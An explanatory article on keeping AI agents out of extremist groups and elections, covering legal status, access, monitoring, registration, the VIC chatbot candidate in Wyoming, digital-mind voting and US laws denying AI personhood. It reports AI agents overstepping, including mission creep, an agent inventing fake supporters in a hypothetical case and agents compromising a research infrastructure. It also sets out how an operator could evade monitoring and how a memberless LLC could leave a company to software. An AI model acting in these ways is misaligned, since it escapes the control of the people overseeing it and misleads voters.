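# Keeping AI systems out of extremist groups and elections: legal status, access, monitoring and registration

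## What would it mean for an AI system to take part in a group or an election?

Keeping AI systems out of extremist groups and elections became a practical problem in AI governance when companies began to sell systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Such a system can run a social media account, write to strangers, fill in forms and work overnight, which covers much of what a party organiser or a recruiter does. Lawmakers, election authorities and companies have four main ways to keep AI systems out: they can deny them legal status, restrict access to them, monitor their use, and require registration or proof of identity. Each stops only some kinds of participation, so it helps to settle first what the participant is and what participating involves.

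### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts, with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes systems that answer from systems that act, and says recent agents can plan a procedure, break a broad goal into smaller ones, use tools and coordinate with other systems.

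*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) draws the line more exactly. On its working definition, a system is agentic if it works out and carries out a sequence of actions by itself, and if those actions change the state of other systems. The requirement about changing other systems matters most here. A chatbot that drafts a recruitment letter has changed nothing until somebody sends the letter. An agent sends it, and any mistake in the letter goes out too. The same framework gives a compact formula for an agent:

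aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

Here o is what the agent observes at step t, m is its memory, θ is the underlying model, and a is the action that the rule π selects. A second rule, mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ), updates the memory after each step. Without memory, an agent could not keep up one persona for months or recall what a possible recruit confided last week.

The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as the tools and permissions it has and the systems it can communicate with. It also defines autonomy as a matter of degree. A highly autonomous agent decides and acts on its own, while one with low autonomy stops often for approval. The same model can therefore help someone draft text or campaign all night, depending on which accounts it can access and how often it needs approval.

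Governments have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which acknowledges this lack of consensus and instead lists common features, namely some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. A statute that barred "AI agents" from some activity would need its own definition, and people would try to stay just outside it, perhaps by having a volunteer approve messages five hundred at a time.

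### The people and companies behind an agent

The provider is the company that develops an AI model or offers it as a service. The operator is the person or organization that starts an agent and gives it its task. One provider may serve millions of operators, most of whom it knows only by a payment card and an email address.

A legal person is a human or organization that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A natural person is a human being. Legal persons can generally hold some rights, such as owning a bank account, but other rights, most notably voting, usually belong only to natural persons. Giving an AI system the legal standing of a company would therefore not by itself give it a vote.

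How much control a provider keeps depends on how it releases the model. Most of the strongest models run only on computers belonging to the provider or its partners. Operators reach them by sending requests over the internet, and the provider can refuse a request or close an account. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases from that month, by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all of which work this way. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model outside the developer's control. No one can then switch it off remotely. It may be weaker than the best closed models, but an operator who wants short, persuasive messages may not need the best.

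### Formal and practical participation

In a hypothetical case, a small political group has three hundred members, a mailing list and accounts on several social networks. Its secretary sets up an AI agent, gives it the passwords and tells it to recruit new members and win votes for the group's candidate in the spring council election. The secretary is the operator, and the company whose model the agent runs on is the provider. Within an hour, the agent has begun replying to comments under the group's posts.

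Participation in a group or an election can be formal or practical. Formal participation means holding a role that the law or a group's rules recognise, such as voter, candidate, member or director. Practical participation means doing a group's or campaign's work, such as recruiting, posting or persuading, with or without a recognised role. An AI agent with no formal role may soon be the most active participant in a group's work. An AI system could also hold a formal role without doing any work, for example if a group elected it honorary chair for publicity while humans continued to do everything.

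How a ban would work depends on whether an AI system holds a formal role or only takes part in practice. Formal roles require registration, so the official who keeps the electoral roll, checks the nomination papers or maintains the company register can refuse the entry. Practical participation involves no such check, so somebody has to notice the conduct, establish that an AI system is behind it, and then trace it to a person. Enforcement is harder still with extremist groups, since a clandestine group may keep no membership list. If a government has proscribed the secretary's group (banned it by law, so that membership and support are crimes), the agent's daily work might change little, but the secretary's legal position would be very different.

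Not all practical participation needs to be prevented. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about AI swarms, in which many agents run separate personas and coordinate towards one aim. But they accept that AI tools could widen civic engagement by helping people who lack the time or language skills to take part, provided that users disclose the tools and impersonate nobody. A rule broad enough to cover everything the secretary's agent does would probably also cover a translation tool.

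### Whose aim the agent pursues

So far the agent has done what the secretary asked. Suppose recruitment stalls after a week, and the agent invents forty supporters with names and photographs to make the group look popular. The secretary never asked for that, but it serves the aim the secretary set. Suppose instead that the agent drops the candidate and starts promoting a cause nobody gave it. This would be a different kind of event, because no person set the aim. The same would be true if agents organised among themselves without an operator planning it.

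There is decent evidence that agents overstep. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, and found that it often misjudges what the user wanted and that "mission creep" is common, though this is one reviewer's impression. In a more serious episode, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents can break through such a boundary while still pursuing their assigned goal by an unauthorised route, so the episode is better evidence of overreach than of new aims. Neither case involves an agent that took up a political cause of its own.

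The difference affects who can be held responsible. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* finds that the policy literature broadly treats an agent either as a tool for pursuing a goal or as something that acts on behalf of a particular principal. Both views assume that the goal belongs to a person. They fit the agent that posts as instructed and, less well, the agent that invents supporters, because one can ask whether the secretary should have foreseen it. If nobody gave the agent its aim, neither view offers an obvious person to hold to account except whoever left the agent running.

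### Where each of the four means acts

Denying an AI system legal status keeps it out of roles such as voter or candidate. In the example, an election official would reject any attempt to enrol or nominate the agent. Some legislatures have gone further and passed statutes that deny AI systems legal personhood altogether. These measures barely affect the secretary, because the agent does not need a role to send messages.

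Access restriction withholds the model or the accounts, ideally before the agent has done anything. The provider could refuse to serve the secretary or build its model to decline such tasks, and the social networks could close the accounts. Anthropic already restricts access to Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2 but has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and TecAdmin reports that it goes to organisations that pass a verification programme and to certain enterprise customers. But checking customers for expertise in biology is easier than telling a lawful party from an extremist one.

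Monitoring detects conduct while it happens or afterwards. A provider can inspect the instructions and outputs that pass through its servers, and a social network can look for accounts that behave oddly. Monitoring is difficult partly because AI agents act quickly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight were developed for systems with identifiable moments when a human could step in. There are few such moments when an agent answers two hundred messages an hour.

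Registration links an AI agent to someone who can be held responsible. An agent identifier is a record attached to the agent that shows what it is and who answers for it. If the secretary's agent had one, a complaint about a message would lead to the secretary. A personhood credential is digital proof that an account belongs to a real, distinct human, without revealing who. It would make forty invented supporters much harder to create, but it would do less about the secretary's own account, because the secretary is human and can pass the check before handing the account to the agent.

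A determined secretary could get around many of these measures. If the secretary runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider can refuse requests or see what the agent is doing. If the agent then posts only through the secretary's own verified account and carries no identifier, the social network is the main party left that could notice anything, and it would have to infer from behaviour alone that a machine was writing.

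### How long and how independently agents can work

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

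Figures from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, a critic of the more dramatic forecasts, applies a stricter standard of 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents reach it only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on some of the regular work of the research institute Epoch AI, such as graphic design and research planning, and the leading models scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*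 (Hong, 2026), tested six newer models and found that none met the standard for an employee.

AI systems seem to be limited more by poor judgement than by a lack of persistence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. This is a company's account of a single demonstration, on the kind of work that agents do best.

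None of these tests involved recruiting or campaigning, so they apply only loosely to the secretary's agent. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, and much of the agent's work similarly consists of short, separate tasks. If, for illustration, the agent handled each short message acceptably 80% of the time, about 800 of a thousand messages would come out well. Most of the failures would do no harm, though an embarrassing one might expose the agent. A plan of ten steps, each depending on the one before, would succeed only about 11% of the time if each step had the same 80% success rate.

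So an agent today could realistically post, reply and write to strangers for weeks, as in the example, while the secretary checks on it now and then. It is much less likely to be able to devise a winning strategy unaided, or work out which local quarrel will decide the council seat. Keeping a wary recruit's trust for months probably falls somewhere in between. These limits may soon change, given that OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

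## Can an AI system vote, stand for office or hold a public post?

Election officials can turn away an AI system that applies to vote or stand, but people have tried to put AI systems into office, usually by standing themselves and promising to do what the system decides. The longest-running attempt is in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where Victor Miller, who works at the local library, has campaigned since 2024 for a chatbot he calls VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen).

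### Victor Miller and VIC in 2024

Miller built VIC on OpenAI's GPT-4 and entered the 2024 race for mayor, describing himself as the chatbot's "meat avatar". NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election* describes his plan to attend the ceremonies and let VIC decide which legislation to sign or veto. He listed the candidate as "Vic" on his application, and the city clerk, Kristina Jones, certified it on May 31.

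Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, wrote to Jones on June 10 that VIC was ineligible because the bot was neither a qualified elector nor a registered voter. A qualified elector is a person who meets the legal conditions for voting, and Wyoming requires candidates to meet them too. Jones replied two days later that she disagreed. She argued that Miller was the candidate even if he chose to take direction from a bot, because he was a qualified elector who had filled out the paperwork in person and given his own contact details (Wolfson, 2024, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*).

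The columnist Lange (2024) pointed out in *Wyoming Voters Deserve Better Than The Circus In Cheyenne* that Jones never contested that a bot cannot run. The two officials disagreed about whom the application named. Gray said that Wyoming law forbids a pseudonym on a candidate's form, but the city's form told applicants to write their name exactly as they wished it to appear, and Jones thought a municipal clerk should not interfere with that choice. Lange considered the pseudonym the real issue, since politicians have always been free to take advice from any source they like.

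The county clerk decided on July 5 to list Miller, not VIC, on the ballot. Lee (2024) explained in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that Wyoming may print the name by which a candidate is generally known, but that Miller was not generally known as VIC. He had repeatedly told interviewers that he and the program were separate. VIC therefore could not be his nickname, and it could not be a candidate itself because it was not a registered voter. Jones's reading had depended on Miller and VIC being one candidate, which Miller's own publicity made hard to maintain.

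On the eve of the vote, ABC News' *Political newcomers seek to beat U.S. House, Senate incumbents in Wyoming* said that local officials had allowed VIC, "in essence", to appear on the ballot as Miller. Lee had insisted that no AI candidate was running in the county. Both descriptions are fair, because the ballot listed an ordinary human candidate, but anyone who had followed the campaign knew that a vote for him was meant as a vote for the chatbot.

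Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and the incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286, according to Thier (2024) in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*. Miller came fourth of six. The result is poor evidence of how many people would accept government by AI, because it concerns one unusual candidate with hardly any organization behind him. However, Miller told Thier that most of his voters must have been strangers, because he has only a handful of family and friends.

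### The 2026 Senate application

On May 19, 2026, Miller announced another run, this time for the US Senate. He said that he and his nephew, Landon Miller, who would run for Cheyenne's city council, would both be meat avatars. Miller applied for the Republican primary under the single name "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application and asked him to resubmit it in the proper form and to clarify that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. Miller did neither and sued instead.

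The complaint was mostly about names. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) describes its arguments. Miller argued that state law lets a candidate use the name by which he is generally known, and that no other Senate candidate was called Victor. He said newspapers had printed "Victor Miller" in 2024 only because their house style calls for a full name on first reference. He also complained that Gray had required written confirmation of personhood from him and from no other candidate. The complaint listed eleven causes of action, including compelled speech under the First Amendment and unequal treatment under the Fourteenth.

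Reports conflict on when Miller sued. Winger (2026), in *Wyoming Republican U.S. Senate Candidate Files Federal Lawsuit*, dates the lawsuit to Thursday, May 28. Judge Alan B. Johnson of the federal district court denied Miller's request for a temporary restraining order the next day, May 29, according to both the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026) and KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*. Gray did not announce the ruling until June 4. That same day, McFarland reported that Miller had sued on "Monday", which would be June 1, after the ruling. Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026) reports that Miller amended his complaint after the denial, so McFarland was probably describing the amended version.

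A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that holds a situation in place until a court can hear the case properly. An applicant normally has to show, among other things, that they are likely to win and that without the order they will suffer harm no later ruling could repair. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State, Johnson found that Miller was unlikely to succeed on the merits and had suffered no irreparable harm. That summary comes from the winning side and gives the ballot-name rules as the reason for the rejection, so the order is weak authority for any general rule about AI candidates. The much-quoted line that a candidate "must be a human being" is Gray's own statement of the law.

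Johnson dismissed the case without prejudice on September 22, which means that Miller may bring the claim again (Wyoming Public Media, *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate*, 2026). By then the seat was out of Miller's reach for this cycle, because Harriet Hageman had won the Republican nomination five weeks earlier (Wyoming Public Media, *Hageman wins Republican primary for Senate, Byrd wins Democratic vote*, 2026). Neither ruling, as reported, decided whether a state may exclude a human candidate because he promises to obey a chatbot.

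### What the elector rule covers

A footnote in Open Primaries Education Fund's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum In Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) notes that Wyoming's constitution uses the word "electors" for the people qualified to vote or run for office. This rule is easier to apply than a law aimed at AI systems because nobody has to define an AI system. The official only has to check whether the applicant is a person who meets the conditions for voting, such as citizenship, residence and age. A chatbot does not qualify, however capable it is. Neither does a company, although it is a legal person, so the statutes in some states that deny AI systems legal personhood add little here.

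The US Constitution would also keep VIC out of the Senate. A senator must be at least thirty, have been a citizen for nine years and live in the state when elected. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that states cannot add their own qualifications for members of Congress. A state can therefore ask a Senate applicant to show that he meets the federal conditions, which VIC plainly does not. A state that barred every candidate who had promised to follow a chatbot would probably be adding a qualification, and would also face a free-speech challenge.

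Landon Miller's candidacy shows how easily a human proxy can satisfy the rule. He made the same pledge as his uncle, Victor Miller, in the same year, but he filed under his full name, and KOWB found him on the city's list as one of nine candidates for the Ward 1 seat. He lost the election to Maren Kallas, according to Shortgo's *Cheyenne election results* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the two men sought different offices and dealt with different officials. Still, it fits with what Wolfson wrote in 2024: there would have been very little legal ground to stop Victor Miller if he had put his own name on the form.

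### The human who promises to obey

Victor Miller told Wyoming Public Media that the meat avatar system is "bulletproof". It more or less is as a way onto the ballot, provided the human uses a real name. It is a much less reliable way of giving an AI system power, because the human's promise to follow the AI is not binding. Had Miller won in 2024, he would have held all the mayor's legal powers. He could have ignored VIC from his first day, and the voters could have done nothing about it until the next election.

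Germany's Basic Law frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions, and the French constitution voids any binding mandate on a member of parliament. These clauses protect a representative who breaks a promise to follow a chatbot, but they do not stop her from keeping it, because no official checks how legislators reach their decisions.

It is also unclear which system the promise refers to. In June 2024, partway through the campaign, OpenAI cut off VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Thier reports that Miller quickly built a second version on the same service and that it worked identically. He has since worked on a custom-made system. If a provider cut off a sitting mayor's system, he would have to decide for himself until he found a replacement, which might judge the same planning application differently. The provider would therefore hold some of the practical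 power. Miller would hold more, because he writes VIC's instructions and chooses which questions to put to it. When Thier remarked that VIC's ideals resembled Miller's and asked why he did not run himself, Miller replied that he was as much part of the problem as other people. But relying on VIC would not have removed him from the decision, because he built, configured and consulted it.

Is a politician who acts on a chatbot's decisions worse than one who follows a party whip or a donor? Lange observes that Miller's voters at least knew in advance that he would defer to a chatbot, which is a reasonable defence. Voters can judge an open pledge, and they can remove the mayor if they dislike the results. But nobody can hold a chatbot to account in the way they can a party whip, who can be questioned and has a reputation to lose. A mayor who answers every complaint with "VIC decided" is still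 legally responsible, though he may persuade people that he is not.

A secret proxy would be harder to deal with. A councillor could follow a chatbot's advice on every vote without telling anyone, and an election official would have no reason to investigate. Courts in common-law countries can set aside an executive decision if the official handed it over to somebody with no authority to make it, so a resident who lost a permit that way would have an arguable case. A legislator's vote is much better protected from challenge, because courts rarely ask why a member voted as she did. A duty to disclose the use of AI in official decisions would cover more cases, but a councillor who reads advice on a private phone could ignore the duty with little risk.

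### AI Steve, Diella and Path to Rebirth

In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion with an AI persona called AI Steve. The persona talked with constituents at any hour and collected their policy ideas, which a panel of local volunteers would then rate. Endacott said he would vote in Parliament according to the results. He came last, with 179 votes. Britain does not require a parliamentary candidate to be a registered voter, but it does require a person of at least eighteen with British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizenship, so an AI system cannot stand there, as in Wyoming. Endacott was the legal candidate and would have been the member of Parliament if elected.

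The label "AI candidate" covers both AI Steve and VIC, but Endacott planned a smaller role for his AI system than Miller did. AI Steve was mainly a channel between constituents and a human, with input from volunteers along the way, and so resembled an elaborate opinion survey. Miller wanted VIC to make the decisions.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had launched earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with him. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. In October Rama announced plans for 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his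 Socialist Party, to take notes and suggest replies to opponents.

The title of minister is probably the least important part of the arrangement. If software ranks the bids for a road contract and a hurried official approves whichever comes first, the software has real influence whether or not anyone calls it a minister. The decree covers only the formal question, so to find out who holds power over Albanian procurement, we would need to know how often officials depart from the system's ranking and who can change its criteria.

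In September 2025, Koki Okumura, the new leader of the Japanese party Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI system would lead the party and that he would act as its assistant. Okumura, a doctoral student who worked on AI, had succeeded Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who came second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Ishimaru founded the party in January 2025 and stepped down after it won no seats in that summer's elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house. Okumura said the AI system would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources but would not dictate members' political activities. He remained the leader for official purposes.

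Path to Rebirth differs from the others because leading a party is not a public office. A private association can largely decide for itself what its officers do and whose advice they follow. If election law requires only a responsible human on the registration form, the members can treat an AI system as their leader and name a person on the form. The party had no seats at the time, so leading it carried very little political power.

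### Copies and the principle of one person, one vote

Miller supports VIC because he thinks AI would govern better than politicians do. But competence is not the basis for the right to vote, since a professor of economics gets one ballot like everyone else. The more serious argument for political rights is based on the AI system's own interests. If some future system could be harmed or wronged, laws would affect its interests, and it might have a claim to a say in them.

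Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine claims of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). The paper is about future minds that run on computers and have morally important interests. Nobody has shown that VIC has such interests. Shulman and Bostrom argue that many moral and political practices rest on facts about human beings that need not hold for digital minds. For example, a human voter takes about eighteen years to raise, while a digital mind can be copied as fast as someone can find the hardware to run it.

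Equal voting depends on that slowness. Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters and gives every digital mind a vote. Whoever runs 10,001 copies of a loyal system then controls 10,001 of the 20,001 votes, a majority even if every human turns out and votes the other way. Most elections would take far fewer. If h humans vote and a share p of them, more than half, back the leading candidate, the trailing candidate needs only

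c > h(2p − 1)

copies to win. With 10,000 human votes split 52% to 48%, that comes to 401 copies. In Cheyenne's 2024 primary, 6,287 copies voting for one candidate would have beaten Collins's total. The copies would have to exist only long enough to vote, so the price of an election would be roughly the price of renting the computers for a day.

If each copy of an AI system could vote, an operator could check how a system would vote and then copy it. Money would buy votes much more directly than it does through campaign spending, where the donor still has to persuade somebody. It is fair to object that human populations also grow unevenly and no democracy takes votes away from large families, but children take years to reach voting age and then often disagree with their parents.

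Treating 10,001 copies as one mind with one vote is plausible at the moment of copying, but becomes less so as the copies run separately and develop different memories and goals. Identical twins each have a vote, though they began as one embryo. A single model today can also hold many conversations at once, so it is unclear whether the voter would be the model, each conversation or a persona that lasts across several. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, raised a related puzzle about artificial beings that could divide and merge at will.

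There are several ways to keep the copying of AI systems from deciding elections, and each has a drawback. The law could assign one vote to each original and make its copies share it. That would remove the incentive to copy, but a copy that had lived separately for decades would still hold only a tiny fraction of a vote, and the law would need a reliable record of which system came from which. Alternatively, a government could license the creation of any mind that would have a vote. Votes would stay equal, but the government would control reproduction in a way that most people would find intolerable if a state did the same to humans.

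A third possibility is to give digital minds a fixed share of seats, regardless of how many digital minds there are. This abandons equal votes, but some democracies already do that. Wyoming elects as many US senators as California with well under a fiftieth of the population. The law could also protect digital minds without giving them a vote, as it does children, and appoint someone to speak for them. This arrangement is the easiest to introduce, but a human majority could also neglect it more easily than the others.

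### The case for eventual inclusion

The copying problem makes it unclear how to count digital minds, but it does not show that they have no claim to be counted. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that they might have one. Their first premise is that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Their second is that there could be artificial beings that differ from humans in no relevant respect. Such beings would therefore deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. The argument does not establish that anyone will build such a being, and a critic can reject the second premise by holding that biology matters in itself. But being manufactured or made of silicon is not obviously a better reason for exclusion than those earlier electorates gave.

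Moral consideration alone does not give a digital mind a claim to vote, but the usual argument for democracy does, because it holds that people who must live under a law should have some part in making it. If a council could order a digital mind's deletion or set the terms on which it works, the mind would have at least as much at stake as a resident who objects to a parking charge. Permanently excluding digital minds from voting would create a class of beings that others always rule. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but also that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

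An obvious reason to deny AI systems the vote is that they would vote as their operators want. The same argument was once used to exclude people who could think for themselves but whom the law kept dependent. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications on the ground that very poor people had no will of their own, and others said much the same of servants and wives. The claim is closer to literally true of present AI systems, because an operator can rewrite a system's instructions overnight and a provider can retrain the model, so the system would in effect be casting somebody else's vote.

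An AI system would therefore have to be independent before it could be given the vote, and this conflicts with safety. Developers try to keep AI systems correctable so that people can fix them when they go wrong, but the more correctable a system is, the weaker its claim to be a separate voter. A system that nobody could correct would have a stronger claim and would be much more dangerous to enfranchise. This conflict may ease if people learn to verify what a system values without being able to change it at will, but nobody can do that reliably now.

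Votes are harder than resources to divide between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that could benefit enormously, and a compromise that gives the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. If future resources are vast, the compromise leaves humans very well off, while the digital minds give up almost nothing. But a group with 0.01% of the votes can lose everything at the next election, including its 0.01% of the resources, unless a constitution protects its share from the majority. Even then, the group depends on the majority to keep obeying the constitution.

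A legislature can deny votes to AI systems today and grant them later if the evidence changes. Taking the vote away would be harder, because once 10,001 copies had the vote in a town of 10,000, they could defeat any proposal to count them differently. Anyone who wants to keep open the possibility of AI systems voting therefore has good reason to settle the rules on copying while all voters are still human.

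## What do laws denying AI legal personhood prevent?

By September 2026 four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) had passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Without it, a system cannot own property, sign a contract for itself or be a defendant in court, but courts had not allowed AI systems to do these things before these laws either. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found only one government that claimed to have recognised a machine as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017, probably as a publicity stunt, that a robot called Sophia had become a citizen. The four laws therefore change little, and they barely affect an agent that posts or recruits on behalf of a human.

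### The four enacted laws

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about campaigns to give legal rights to animals and nature, rather than about AI, and she told a Senate committee that the farming industry had brought the issue to her. She acknowledged that nobody in Idaho was campaigning for nonhuman personhood, and called her bill "proactive". Her first draft covered "animals", which would have included humans, and did not protect companies. The final version, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It does not affect companies or other legal entities that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022.

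Utah followed in 2024, by votes of 58–11 in the House and 19–6 in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, legislatures, local councils and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban covers the rights and obligations of a human and also those of "a person other than an individual", so a Utah judge cannot give an AI system the legal standing of a company. The law also denies personhood to plants, weather and astronomical objects.

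The Utah ban nominally covers the legislature, but a later legislature could repeal it like any other statute. The ban matters more for judges, who in common-law systems can develop the law themselves. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the ban as vague and unconstitutional on its face in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The group argues in part that the legislature has taken over a decision that belongs to the courts.

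North Dakota and Tennessee took a milder approach by changing how their legal codes define "person". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, in force since April 2023, excludes AI from the term. Liebman points out that this only affects how courts read the word in the state's statutes, and does not forbid anyone from granting personhood. The Assembly's earlier draft would have denied AI systems, and even corporations, both personhood and "any right personhood entails".

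Tennessee's definition of a "person" became law in April 2026, after votes of 93–2 and 26–6. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the definition in the state's code excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cited VIC, the chatbot candidate in Wyoming, as one reason for the bill, but Wyoming had kept VIC off the ballot without such a law.

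### The bills in Oklahoma, Ohio and Missouri

Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to deny AI legal personhood. Its House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but the Senate never took a final vote. BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists the bill as dead from May 14. The bill resembled Idaho's law and had a similar clause to protect existing companies.

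The Ohio and Missouri bills are longer and spell out what an AI system may not do. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), as introduced, contains four main bans:

- **Marriage:** an AI system could not marry a human or another AI system.
- **Company office:** it could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in any similar role.
- **Property:** it could not own anything, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
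- **Liability:** nobody could hold the AI system itself liable. Responsibility for harm would fall on the owner or user who directed or employed it.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* contains the same four bans. Neither bill was among the four enacted laws that AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted as of September 1. HB 1746 has probably lapsed, because Missouri does not carry bills over between years. Ohio's session runs to the end of 2026.

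The liability clause would change more than the other three. Suppose the secretary's AI agent, which recruits for a small political group, accuses a rival candidate of theft without being told to. Ohio's bill would make the secretary responsible for the harm, because the clause applies whether or not the system behaved as intended. The developer would be liable only for a defect or negligence. A court today might reach the same result, but it would first have to decide whether the secretary had been careless.

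Both bills also declare that AI systems are not sentient. This adds nothing to the four bans, because the law has treated companies, which are not sentient either, as persons for centuries.

### What an agent can do without legal status

The secretary's agent needs nothing that these laws withhold. It writes to strangers through the secretary's accounts, and the secretary pays the provider. If the agent buys advertising, the contract is between the secretary and the social network. Persuading a voter, unlike signing a lease, is not a legal act, so the agent does not need legal capacity to do it.

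The Idaho and Utah statutes contain no penalties and impose no duties on people who run AI agents. A Utah prosecutor who discovered an agent recruiting for a violent group could not charge anyone under the personhood statute and would have to use another law, such as a terrorism statute.

The laws leave some formal roles open to AI systems. Utah's statute binds only government bodies, so a private club in Salt Lake City could elect a chatbot as its chair, much as the Japanese party Path to Rebirth made an AI system its leader. Ohio's bill would probably void that appointment if the club were incorporated, but a clandestine group has no reason to care whether its appointments are legally valid.

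### How a company could be left to software

An AI system might get most of the practical benefits of legal personhood by controlling a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law already allows this. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, known as members, are generally not personally liable for its debts. The members run an LLC largely by a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

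1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that the system runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder leaves, so that the company has no members.

The company is still a legal person. The AI system has no rights of its own, but nobody inside the company has the authority to overrule it. Bayern calls this "thin" legal personhood, because it covers basic legal functions and leaves constitutional rights aside. The state can still regulate the company or dissolve it.

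The method does not require advanced AI. One of Bayern's examples is an algorithmic escrow agent, a program that could hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers. Such a program would have more trouble handling a lawsuit, and a company that fails to respond to one loses by default. Bayern proposes that the founder retain a lawyer at the start, with power only to defend the company.

If a court insisted that every LLC have a member, the founder could create two companies, A and B, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Delaware's corporation statute stops a corporation from voting its own shares through another company it controls, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule. The founder could also keep human members who cannot act. On Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands who can change nothing unless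 they all agree.

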